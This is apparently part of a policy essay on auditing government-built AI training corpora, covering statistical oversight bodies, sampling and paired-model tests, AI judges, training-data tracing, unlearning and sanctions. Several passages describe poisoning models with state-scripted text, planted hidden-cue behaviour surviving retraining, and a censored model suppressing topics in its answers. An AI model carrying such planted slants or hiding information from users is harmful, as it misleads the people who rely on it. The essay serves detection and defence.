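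A bad finding leads to recommendations, and the chief statistician posts those "appropriate for public dissemination" with a note on progress. The regulation calls for standards on what to do about a statistical agency that persistently breaks the rules, but it mentions none for a department, although departments are the more likely source of political pressure. In *The Public Trust Rule Turns One*, Nancy Potok pointed to the lack of consequences and said the most effective oversight she had seen came from data users who complained to Congress.

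| Review | Who chooses the reviewers | What becomes public | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| European peer review | Eurostat | The team's report | The office promises improvements, and Eurostat checks them yearly |
| British assessment | The regulator, from its own staff | The regulator's judgement and requirements | The regulator can suspend or cancel accreditation |
| US compliance review | Usually the president, who appoints the inspector general | The inspector's report and a list of recommendations | The chief statistician tracks the recommendations |

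### What happened to the inspectors general

In January 2025 President Trump fired 17 inspectors general at once, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and substantive reason that the law required. Those who sued had worked at eight departments and agencies. Four of the departments (Agriculture, Education, Health and Human Services, and Labor) house seven of the 16 statistical agencies.

Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law but did not give the inspectors their jobs back, CBS News reported. She did not think the failure to give notice justified reinstating them, according to Government Executive (2025). She also postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the inspectors' case, *Storch v. Hegseth*, as ongoing.

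The Supreme Court decided in June 2026 that a president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*, 2026). After this ruling, Congress probably could not protect the head of a corpus office or its auditor from dismissal if they worked in the executive branch. Congress could instead put the auditor under its own authority, like the Government Accountability Office.

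The inspectors' offices have also shrunk. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that the average Cabinet department's office lost 19 percent of its staff between December 2024 and May 2026. In the six months to March 2026, these offices issued 15 percent fewer audit reports than their average for 2020 to 2024. The Partnership, a non-profit that campaigns for a stronger civil service, did not assess the reports' quality. A 43-day government shutdown fell in the same six months, so politics may not explain the whole drop. At the Education Department, though, audit reports fell by 66 percent. The department also seems to have lost an acting inspector general over a report critical of its layoffs, according to Newhouse's *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally mandated activities, inspector general reports* (2026). The inspector general's office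 there is responsible for reviewing the much-reduced education statistics centre.

Inspectors general still publish criticism. The Labor Department's inspector general audited the mistimed releases of 2024 and found fault with software and procedures at BLS, as Revell (2026) reported in *BLS took steps to fix data release failures*. But an inspector who criticized a cabinet secretary's orders would take a much greater personal risk.

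The British model looks like the best base for auditing a corpus, with an auditor whom the legislature appoints and the government cannot dismiss. The auditor should publish each report in full, except for private information, without needing anyone's approval. Foreign experts could join every second or third audit to catch habits that the auditor and the office have both stopped noticing. The law should also limit the auditor's powers, because South Korea's auditors used coercive questioning when auditing official statistics.

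### Checking the corpus against outside records

An auditor needs to compare the corpus with a source the office did not produce. For news, one candidate is State Media Monitor, a database that rates government control of media outlets. Li and colleagues took its list of 640 outlets, had a language model propose their web addresses, checked these by hand and counted the pages from each address. An auditor could quickly do the same for a national corpus.

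The list reflects judgements, such as the decision to relabel Voice of America's parent in 2025. Among English pages from US state media, that change raised the share labelled as controlled from zero to 58.3 percent. An auditor who used the old labels for one release and the new labels for the next would report a large change even if the corpus had stayed the same. Both releases need the same labels, and ideally the auditor would publish the results under each year's list.

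Web addresses are no help with documents that ministries deliver directly, or with official text that other people have copied. For these the auditor can search for shared wording. Suppose a press release from the mining ministry contains 300 five-word sequences and a newspaper article contains 400, with no sequence repeated. If they have 80 in common, their cosine similarity is

80 / √(300 × 400) = 0.23

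This is just above the 0.2 threshold that Waight and colleagues used for Chinese state text. The auditor needs the government's scripts to run the search, so the law should let the auditor demand every press release and every text that a ministry has sent to newspapers for publication.

Someone still has to read the matches, because a union leaflet that quotes the press release at length to attack it would also match. A version that an official had paraphrased with a language model might share hardly any five-word sequences with the original and be missed. Phrase matching therefore gives a rough minimum for copied text, but it cannot measure how much of the corpus repeats the government's message in other words.

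Comparing the result with a familiar source makes it easier to judge. The state text that Waight and colleagues found made up only 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, but that was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

Rejection rates can also reveal a change between releases. Suppose the office's filter rejected 12 percent of documents critical of the government in March and 20 percent in June, while the rate for favourable documents stayed at 10 percent. The June filter may be harsher on critical documents, or more of the critical documents in the June batch may have been bad scans. The auditor can distinguish between these explanations by running the March and June filters on both batches.

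| Critical documents | March filter rejects | June filter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| March batch | 12% | 19% |
| June batch | 13% | 20% |

The new filter adds seven percentage points with either batch, and the new batch adds one with either filter. The log should then show who changed the filter and why. This test works only if the office keeps the rejected documents as well as their scores.

### What a random sample can find

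A person has to read some of the documents, and nobody can read 100 million. To compare two releases, an auditor can draw a random sample from each. If state-scripted text makes up a share p₁ of the first release and p₂ of the second, the number of documents needed from each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 2 to 3 percent, n is 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800. One person could read both samples in a little over six weeks at two minutes per item.

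That calculation assumes the reader never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that software identifies 90 percent of the scripted documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 2.78 percent of the first release and 3.67 percent of the second. Because the gap is narrower and false positives raise both rates, the auditor would need about 6,200 documents from each release.

Classification errors do more harm to a corpus audit when they affect one side more than the other, because they can then hide a slant or create the appearance of one. Ceron and colleagues had two AI models sort between about 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each pretraining corpus into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. On a test set of US news articles, the models identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. At those rates, a collection with equal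 numbers of each would appear to lean right by 56 to 44 percent, even before counting articles wrongly labelled as left- or right-leaning. The gap was smaller, 89 against 81 percent, on documents from a training corpus. Missing more left-leaning documents probably made the leftward imbalance in the study look smaller than it was.

People disagree about such labels too. When two annotators judged documents' positions on eight policy issues, their agreement averaged 0.65 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.89 for environmental protection but 0.48 for financial policy. An auditor should therefore have two people label part of every sample and publish how often they disagree.

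Rare documents are much harder to find. Suppose 6,400 scripted documents sit among 100 million. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 6,400 / 100,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.23

So more than three samples in four would contain no scripted documents. The auditor would need to sample about 47,000 documents for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and could not tell from a single scripted document that there were thousands more.

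Software can scan the entire corpus instead, as Waight and colleagues did with 189 million Chinese documents. But even if the software wrongly flagged only one ordinary document in 10,000, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and find at most 6,400 real scripts.

Sampling by subject works better. If all 6,400 scripts are among the corpus's 50,000 documents on mine safety, they make up 12.8 percent of those documents, and a random sample of 100 would contain about 13. The auditor should therefore sample each politically sensitive subject separately and let the opposition, unions and journalists nominate some of the subjects.

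A sample cannot contain documents that officials have removed. A reader could go through 4,000 documents without noticing that 30,000 inspectors' reports were missing. The auditor needs the inspectorate's register and the office's log to find that gap, so sampling cannot replace provenance records.

It is also unknown whether 6,400 scripted documents among 100 million would change a model's answers at all. Waight and colleagues saw a clear shift after training on 6,400 scripted examples, but they put those examples all together at the end of training.

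### Training two models that differ in one thing

The most direct way to measure the effect of disputed material is to train one model with it and another without it. In the mining case, the auditor would train model A on the corpus with the inspectors' reports and model B on the corpus after the ministry withdrew them. Everything else should stay the same, including model size, the order of the remaining documents and post-training.

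Removing the reports also leaves B with less training text. The auditor can replace them with ordinary documents of the same length, but B might then differ from A because of the new documents. To check for this, the auditor can train a third model, C, on a corpus that keeps the reports but has an equally large random set of other documents replaced in the same way. If B's answers differ from A's much more than C's do, the loss of the reports is probably the cause.

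Raters then compare the two models' answers to each question blind and pick the one more favourable to the ministry. If the reports make no difference, each model should win about half the time. The margin of error around a 50 percent result is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With the 144 questions that Waight and colleagues used, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. If the true figure were 55 percent, the auditor would have about a 22 percent chance of detecting the difference from 50 percent. Cutting the margin to 3 points takes about 1,070 questions.

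A small test can therefore produce a misleading pass. To clear a corpus, the auditor should announce in advance the largest acceptable effect, such as 5 points, and pass the corpus only if the whole margin of error falls within that limit. Even a result of exactly 50 percent could not meet a 5-point limit with fewer than 385 questions.

Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers for each political statement. Repeating a question this many times gives a reliable picture of a model's position on that statement, but it adds nothing about subjects that the statements leave out.

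Training also introduces chance. Developers start each model from random numbers, so two models trained on identical text will differ somewhat. Suppose the auditor trains five pairs from different starting numbers, and B gives the more favourable answer in 56, 61, 49, 58 and 52 percent of comparisons. An auditor who had trained only the second pair would have reported a clear effect. But the average across all five is 55.2 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so the result could be chance.

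Training can be repeated affordably if the models are small. It takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about three and a half days on one processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. At $3 an hour, that costs about $250, so five pairs of models cost about $2,500. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 50,000 times as much computation, and a single run would cost $12.5 million at the same rates.

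The savings make the test less realistic, since a small model can mislead in either direction. Waight and colleagues found wider language gaps in larger commercial models, which suggests that a small model could understate the effect. But the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested lost most of their slant in instruction tuning, which suggests that a small model could overstate it.

A model's size may also affect how it generalises. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) found that the training texts with the most influence on a small model's answers often shared words with the question. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential texts were more often related to the question in meaning, and some were in other languages. A large model might therefore learn a ministry's attitude from the corpus, while a small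 one might learn only its phrases.

The auditor can train pairs of models at three or four sizes and see whether the effect grows or shrinks. A steady trend gives some indication of the effect in larger models but doesn't prove it. Training an existing large model further on the disputed text would take less computing than training one from scratch. But the model would see that text last, which could exaggerate its effect, so the auditor should report the result as an upper estimate.

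### Who writes the questions and judges the answers

Whoever chooses the questions can hide an effect, without changing the models, by including enough questions on unrelated subjects. Suppose 48 of the 144 questions concern mine safety and the other 96 concern railways and the weather. The model without the reports gives the more favourable answer on 70 percent of the mining questions, and the two models are even on the rest. The overall figure is 56.7 percent, which is 6.7 points above half and within the margin of 8 points, so the auditor would report no clear effect. For the mining questions alone, the margin is about 14 points, and the result is 20 points above half, so the auditor would report an effect.

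Critics can also slant the test by writing 144 questions about the ministry's three worst accidents. The auditor could invite the ministry, the miners' union and independent researchers to submit questions, draw a fixed number at random from each group, and add questions that people have asked chatbots. The auditor should also publish the subjects, the scoring method and the rule for passing before training starts. Waight and colleagues preregistered the comparison that used human raters. The questions should stay secret until the test is over, because officials who knew them could add documents that answered those questions well and leave the rest of the corpus unchanged.

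Testing in several languages matters because the effect of Chinese scripted news differed between them. Translation can soften or sharpen an answer, so raters who speak the language should also read the originals. Comparing answers across languages cannot replace a paired test, because, as Waight and colleagues warn, companies could remove the difference by translating questions internally, which would leave the influence of state media in place.

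Human raters are slow, so most large tests now use an AI judge, a model that picks between two answers. For GPT-3.5's answers about China, the results from human raters (75.3 percent) and the AI judge (72.6 percent) were close, although the two sets of questions were not identical.

An AI judge can still be biased. If it was trained on the same state text as the models it judges, it might treat official phrases as neutral and miss the difference between two answers. In their study of 37 countries, Waight and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the GPT models and Claude Opus to judge the Claude models, so each judge rated models from its own developer. An auditor would do better to use judges from at least two developers and have human raters check a random sample of the results.

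The order of the answers can also sway an AI judge, so the auditor should submit each pair twice, with the positions swapped. The auditor should also count refusals. Waight and colleagues left out cases in which the AI judge refused to answer, which is reasonable if refusals are rare. But if a judge refused mainly on questions about deadly accidents, dropping those cases would remove the most important part of the test.

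### Tracing an answer to its training documents

A paired test can show that the disputed material changes a model's answers, but not which documents caused the change. Tracing tools work backwards from a single answer to the training data. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, released OLMoTrace, which searches the several trillion tokens of text used to train its OLMo models. It finds long passages that appear word for word in both the answer and the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows the user the documents that contain them, usually within seconds.

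A corpus office could offer a similar search of its own collection. Anyone could then paste in a chatbot's answer and see whether part of it matched a document in the corpus, such as a ministry press release. A match would not prove that the model had learned the passage from the corpus, since the same words might appear on many websites. The search would also miss an attitude conveyed in new wording, such as treating strikes as a nuisance.

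The influence functions that Grosse, Bae and colleagues used can find documents with no wording in common. They estimate how much more likely an answer would become if one training document counted slightly more:

influence ≈ g_answer · H⁻¹ g_document

Here g_document is the change to the model's internal numbers that would make the document easier to predict, and g_answer is the change that would make the answer more likely. If the two point the same way, the document supports the answer. H⁻¹ corrects for some of those numbers being much easier to shift than others.

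Researchers cannot compute H exactly for a large model, so they approximate it, and they usually search only part of the training data. They also estimate the influence of each document separately, so they may miss a slant in an answer that comes from 15,000 similar press releases, each with too little influence to notice. An auditor could add up the scores for each publisher and then test the highest-scoring groups with a pair of small models.

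Both kinds of tool search only the documents the auditor gives them. If a model's answer about the 2019 roof collapse repeats the ministry's account, a search could find the press release, but not an inspection report that was never in the corpus.

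## Correcting a corpus and its models after interference

Suppose an audit confirms that the mining ministry had 30,000 inspection reports removed from the national corpus, and that models trained on the remaining text, which includes the ministry's press releases, produce more favourable assessments of the ministry. The corpus office can restore the reports within a day. The models are harder to repair, because nobody can find and delete the press releases inside a model.

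Correcting a trained model is harder than correcting a published statistic. When the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) revises its statistics, it marks the affected column with an "[r]" and explains in a note which figures changed and why. Anyone who used the old figure can replace it and redo the calculation. Training spreads the effect of each document across billions of parameters. By the time of the audit, the developer may have discarded the corpus or passed the model on to other companies, and may never hear about the problem.

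The right repair also depends on what the officials did. If they added scripted articles, developers will want to remove the articles' effect on the model. If they withheld inspection reports, as in the mining case, there is nothing to remove, and developers need to train the model on the missing text. Much of the research on repairing models is about removal, so it offers less help with withheld text.

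### Notices and corrected releases

The cheapest remedy is a public notice. It should list the affected releases, describe the missing documents and show how much each source's share of the text changed. The office can email notices to developers who sign up and post each one in a format that their software can check automatically.

The notice also has to reach people who never used the corpus. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour one demographic group's opinions over another's, then trained smaller models to imitate their output. The smaller models picked up the preferences even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A company could inherit a slant from another company's model in this way, so developers who receive a notice should publish it alongside any model that others build on.

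A corrected release would restore the reports and list every document that the office had added, removed, relabelled or reweighted. The office could offer the 30,000 reports as a separate package, so that developers do not have to download everything again. DSIT takes a faulty publication down and keeps a copy for anyone who asks, but a faulty corpus should stay online with a warning, because developers need it to work out what their models learned.

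If a system uses the corpus only for retrieval, the developer can repair it by finding and replacing every copy of the files. A survey of research up to August 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), points out that deleted information can survive in search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI agents.

### Training the model further

Developers can also train an existing model on the restored reports. This suits the mining case because the reports supply what was missing, but text used last in training has extra influence, so the model's answers could become too harsh on the ministry. Mixing the reports with ordinary text and testing the model at intervals would reduce that risk.

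Liu and colleagues tested how well further training corrects a political preference. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and scored each model by

agreement = D / (D + R)

D is the number of the model's answers that match the Democratic majority, and R is the number that match the Republican majority. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The researchers gave 11 copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, starting scores from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each copy again on different mixtures of the two sides' answers.

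The outcome depended on the training method. When the copies learned to imitate the answers, a mixture with 40 to 60 percent of the answers from each side brought every copy back to a score of 0.5. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, left the copies close to their starting scores when the mixture was even. The most partisan copies needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mixture.

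A developer who trains a slanted model on balanced text therefore cannot assume that the slant is gone. A real repair would also be harder than the experiment, in which the models had learned their preferences in post-training and the researchers tested them on questions that the corrective training had covered with different wording. A slant from a national corpus would usually start in pretraining and could appear on subjects that nobody thought to correct.

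The evidence on how well such slants survive later training is mixed. Graf and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning removed most of a slant from their larger models. But *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), which reports some success in reducing social stereotypes, concludes that biases become entrenched in pretraining and persist through fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment in which pretraining documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems had effects that lasted through post-training.

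The AI company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model, to remove Chinese state censorship. According to *R1dacted* (2025), the company identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages, and the new version answered openly and reasoned as well as before. However, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a compressed version still gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Developers should therefore test every version they release.

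They should also test the correction in every language, because one that works in English may have little effect in Korean. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), a study of political leanings covering more than 50 countries, reports that models represent political positions inconsistently across languages.

### Removing what a model has learned

Researchers call the removal of learned material "machine unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for reserving the term for methods that meet a strict test:

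Unlearn(model trained on D, F) ≈ Train(D without F)

The repaired model should be nearly indistinguishable from one trained on all the data except the documents to be forgotten. A model that only refuses to discuss the mines fails this test, because the press releases may still influence its other answers.

Many unlearning methods hide material without removing it. Yoon and colleagues describe work in which rephrased questions, a little extra training or compression restored "forgotten" content. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that standard tests miss both knowledge that resurfaces under indirect questions and damage to unrelated knowledge. A repaired model might stop repeating the ministry's safety slogans but still reassure a parent whose son has been offered a job underground.

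Knowledge from a pretraining corpus may also be harder to remove than published results suggest. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares two kinds of knowledge in models that handle both images and text. Knowledge of invented people and places, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning, dropped sharply in the first round of removal, while knowledge of real faces and landmarks from pretraining faded much more slowly.

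A slant is harder to remove than a fact because investigators rarely have a full list of the documents behind it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates removing the influence of particular documents from removing the behaviour a model learned from them. If 200 newspapers copied a ministry's press release, removing the influence of the ministry's own copy would do little to remove the slant. The paper cites experiments in which methods designed for a complete list failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted data.

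Even retraining from scratch can fail for this reason. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a random half of the manipulated examples and retrained the model, but the planted behaviour survived. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) therefore does not treat a retrained model as the gold standard when manipulated data may remain. The planted behaviour was a response to a hidden cue, which a model can learn from few examples. A political slant probably depends more on the number of examples, so removing half of the scripted articles should at least weaken it.

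Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, offer a more hopeful method for developers who no longer have the training data. It relies on task arithmetic. The developer trains a copy of the model on new examples of the suspected corruption, sees how its internal numbers move, and shifts the original's numbers the other way:

corrected = original − α × (copy − original)

Here α sets the size of the shift. The method nearly eliminated planted responses to hidden cues and recovered much of the performance lost to wrong labels. It may work less well against a political slant, such as a ministry's attitude to strikes, because a slant is less regular than either of those faults.

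Xu and colleagues conclude that tests of models still cannot show that material has been completely removed from a whole system, or that it will stay removed after later updates. Waight and colleagues add that it is hard to remove the influence of particular training material without damaging a model's quality.

Retraining on a corrected corpus is the surest remedy if investigators have found all the interference, but a single run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). Few companies would pay that to restore 30,000 reports, but they train new models regularly, so a corpus office should aim to issue its correction before the next runs begin.

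Research on removing dangerous knowledge from models also supports fixing the data first. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out dangerous material before pretraining made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best later safeguards did. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which used medical text, filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. Both papers tested whether someone could deliberately retrain a model to regain the knowledge, which is a harsher test than the removal of a political slant would normally face.

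### What public letters achieve

None of these repairs punishes the officials responsible. In Britain, the usual sanction for misusing statistics is a letter. The Office for Statistics Regulation considered 167 cases in the year to March 2026 and closed half of them within 22 days. According to its *Annual review of casework 2025/26* (2026), it sent 111 private responses and 19 public ones. The regulator also says that private conversations can achieve as much as public criticism, a claim outsiders cannot easily check.

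Public letters sometimes produce corrections. In March 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions claimed that the number of people receiving a health-related benefit had risen by 383 percent. Big Issue reported that this figure included people who had moved from older benefits, and that the true rise was 50 percent. The department corrected its press release after the regulator complained publicly (Markson, 2025, *DWP corrects ‘entirely misleading’ Universal Credit claim*).

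In other cases the letter comes after the correction. On 29 May 2026 the Wales Office announced a £270 billion "increase" in defence spending, but the figure was the total budget for the parliament. An opposition politician complained on 3 June, and the office corrected its post two days later. Markson (2026), in *Stats watchdog*, reports that the UK Statistics Authority's letter followed in August. By then, the authority's enquiries had led the Wales Office to review how it checks press statements and the defence ministry to tighten its wording.

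Politicians can also ignore the letters. During the 2024 election campaign, the authority's chair wrote to all party leaders about using statistics properly. That evening the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, repeated a disputed claim about a £2,000 tax rise 12 times in a televised debate, according to the New Statesman. In a 2026 letter to the opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, the authority's interim chair, Penny Young, could only hope that she "might consider how best to clarify" an inaccurate claim about welfare spending.

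Letters work best when the regulator can show that a statement is false. A regulator could prove that the corpus office had removed 30,000 reports without a lawful ground, but not that the corpus had the wrong balance. The regulator could also suspend the corpus's accreditation. The Office for Statistics Regulation suspended or cancelled 23 accreditations of official statistics in 2025/26. Losing accreditation might harm a corpus office more than a letter would, because developers could set their software to reject unaccredited releases.

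### What EU fines achieve

The European Union's fines for misreported deficits and debts are a heavier penalty. Under Article 8(1) of Regulation 1173/2011, the Council, which represents the member governments, can impose them for serious negligence as well as intentional misreporting. The European Commission investigates and recommends an amount. The fine may not exceed 0.2 percent of GDP.

The Commission starts its calculation from 5 percent of the misreported amount, then adjusts for factors such as intent and cooperation. The figures below come from EU Monitor's *Decision 2015/1289* (2015), the Council of the European Union (2015) and the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/818* (2018). The percentages in the last row are calculated from these figures.

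| | Spain | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| What was misreported | Deficit: health spending in Valencia | Debt: hidden financial transactions in Salzburg |
| When Eurostat received the false figures | March 2012 | 2012 and 2013 |
| Size of the later revision | €1,893 million | €1,192 million |
| Starting point for the fine (5%) | €94.65 million | €59.6 million |
| Fine | €18.93 million, July 2015 | €26.82 million, May 2018 |
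| Fine as a share of the revision | 1.0% | 2.25% |

The Council based both fines on serious negligence by regional bodies. Spain asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul its fine, but the decision remains in force.

Neither fine was needed to correct the figures. Spain had revised its figures immediately, Courthouse News reported, and Austria had corrected its own by April 2014, according to EUbusiness' *Austria misrepresentation of government debt data* (2017). The fines may deter others from keeping quiet about wrong figures. Spain had ignored national auditors' warnings about Valencia for years. Austria's statistical office knew in December 2012 that Salzburg might have misrepresented its accounts but did not tell Eurostat until October 2013.

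This formula would not work for a corpus, because it starts from the gap between a false figure and a corrected one. A law could instead base the fine on the number of documents officials unlawfully removed. But if a national regulator fined the mining ministry, public money would only move between government accounts. It would be better to penalise the responsible officials, for example through disciplinary proceedings, and to let the regulator order the documents' return.

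No international body has this authority over training corpora. National corpus offices could agree on a common code and let foreign reviewers publish their findings, with suspension as the final penalty. But even the International Monetary Fund, whose authority comes from a treaty, took six years to censure Argentina, so a voluntary group would be unlikely to force a quick correction.

### Copies and refusals

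A government that ignores letters and fines still cannot recall copies that others have made. Libraries and universities, including some abroad, could download every release on the day it appears and record its date and fingerprint. The licence would need to let them keep and share their copies permanently, or the government could use copyright to suppress those copies.

American volunteers have shown how quickly people can organise such copying. In February 2025, Harvard Law School's library released an archive of more than 311,000 datasets from the federal catalogue, data.gov. Around the same time, librarians and data specialists formed the Data Rescue Project to save endangered federal data. In the project's post *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies*, Crosby and Pierson (2026) also invite volunteers to monitor changes in the agencies'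 publications.

An archived copy preserves old data, but it cannot replace new data collection or the staff that the US agencies have lost. Likewise, a library could save the 30,000 inspection reports, but the corpus would gradually fall out of date if the ministry stopped inspecting mines.

Developers have some power too, because a government builds a corpus in the hope that they will use it. They can stay with the last sound release, refuse the new one or reduce its weight. In the mining case, 15,000 press releases and 5,000 other items remain. Counting each press release as one-seventh of a document would return the ministry's share from 75 percent to the original 30:

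(15,000 / 7) / (15,000 / 7 + 5,000) = 0.3

This would make the ministry's account less dominant but would not supply the inspectors' findings. Refusal is also easier for a large company with plenty of other text than for a small firm working in a language with little text available. Small firms would benefit most from a library that kept the earlier release.

### When the government wants the slant

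Domestic rules offer little protection when a government wants a slanted corpus and controls the courts and the press. It can appoint a loyal agency head, write the slant into the inclusion rules and ignore a regulator whose criticism the press won't report. Logs and sealed copies may still help a later government repair the damage, as a change of government in Greece helped to expose false deficit figures, but that could take decades.

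Foreign developers can partly protect their own models by labeling each document with its source and limiting the share of text that comes from the government. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a more ambitious use of labels. The researchers marked political answers in the training data with their editorial perspective, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, in the hope that the label "UNBIASED" would later produce more even-handed answers. If this worked in pretraining too, a model might learn facts from state media without adopting the outlets' attitude.

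Because labels based on web addresses miss official text copied onto other sites, developers should also run a small paired training test before using a corpus in a large model. Before building on a finished foreign model, they should check it for omissions as well as slanted answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more words relevant to the topic than the answer did. This kind of comparison can reveal what a model leaves out, but only if users can see its reasoning.

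Developers can fill some gaps with text from exiled journalists, foreign researchers and archives abroad. These sources will cover a famous protest better than a roof collapse in a remote mine. They will also do little for people inside the country if the government allows only models that meet its standards. A foreign company that wants to sell there may comply with those standards.
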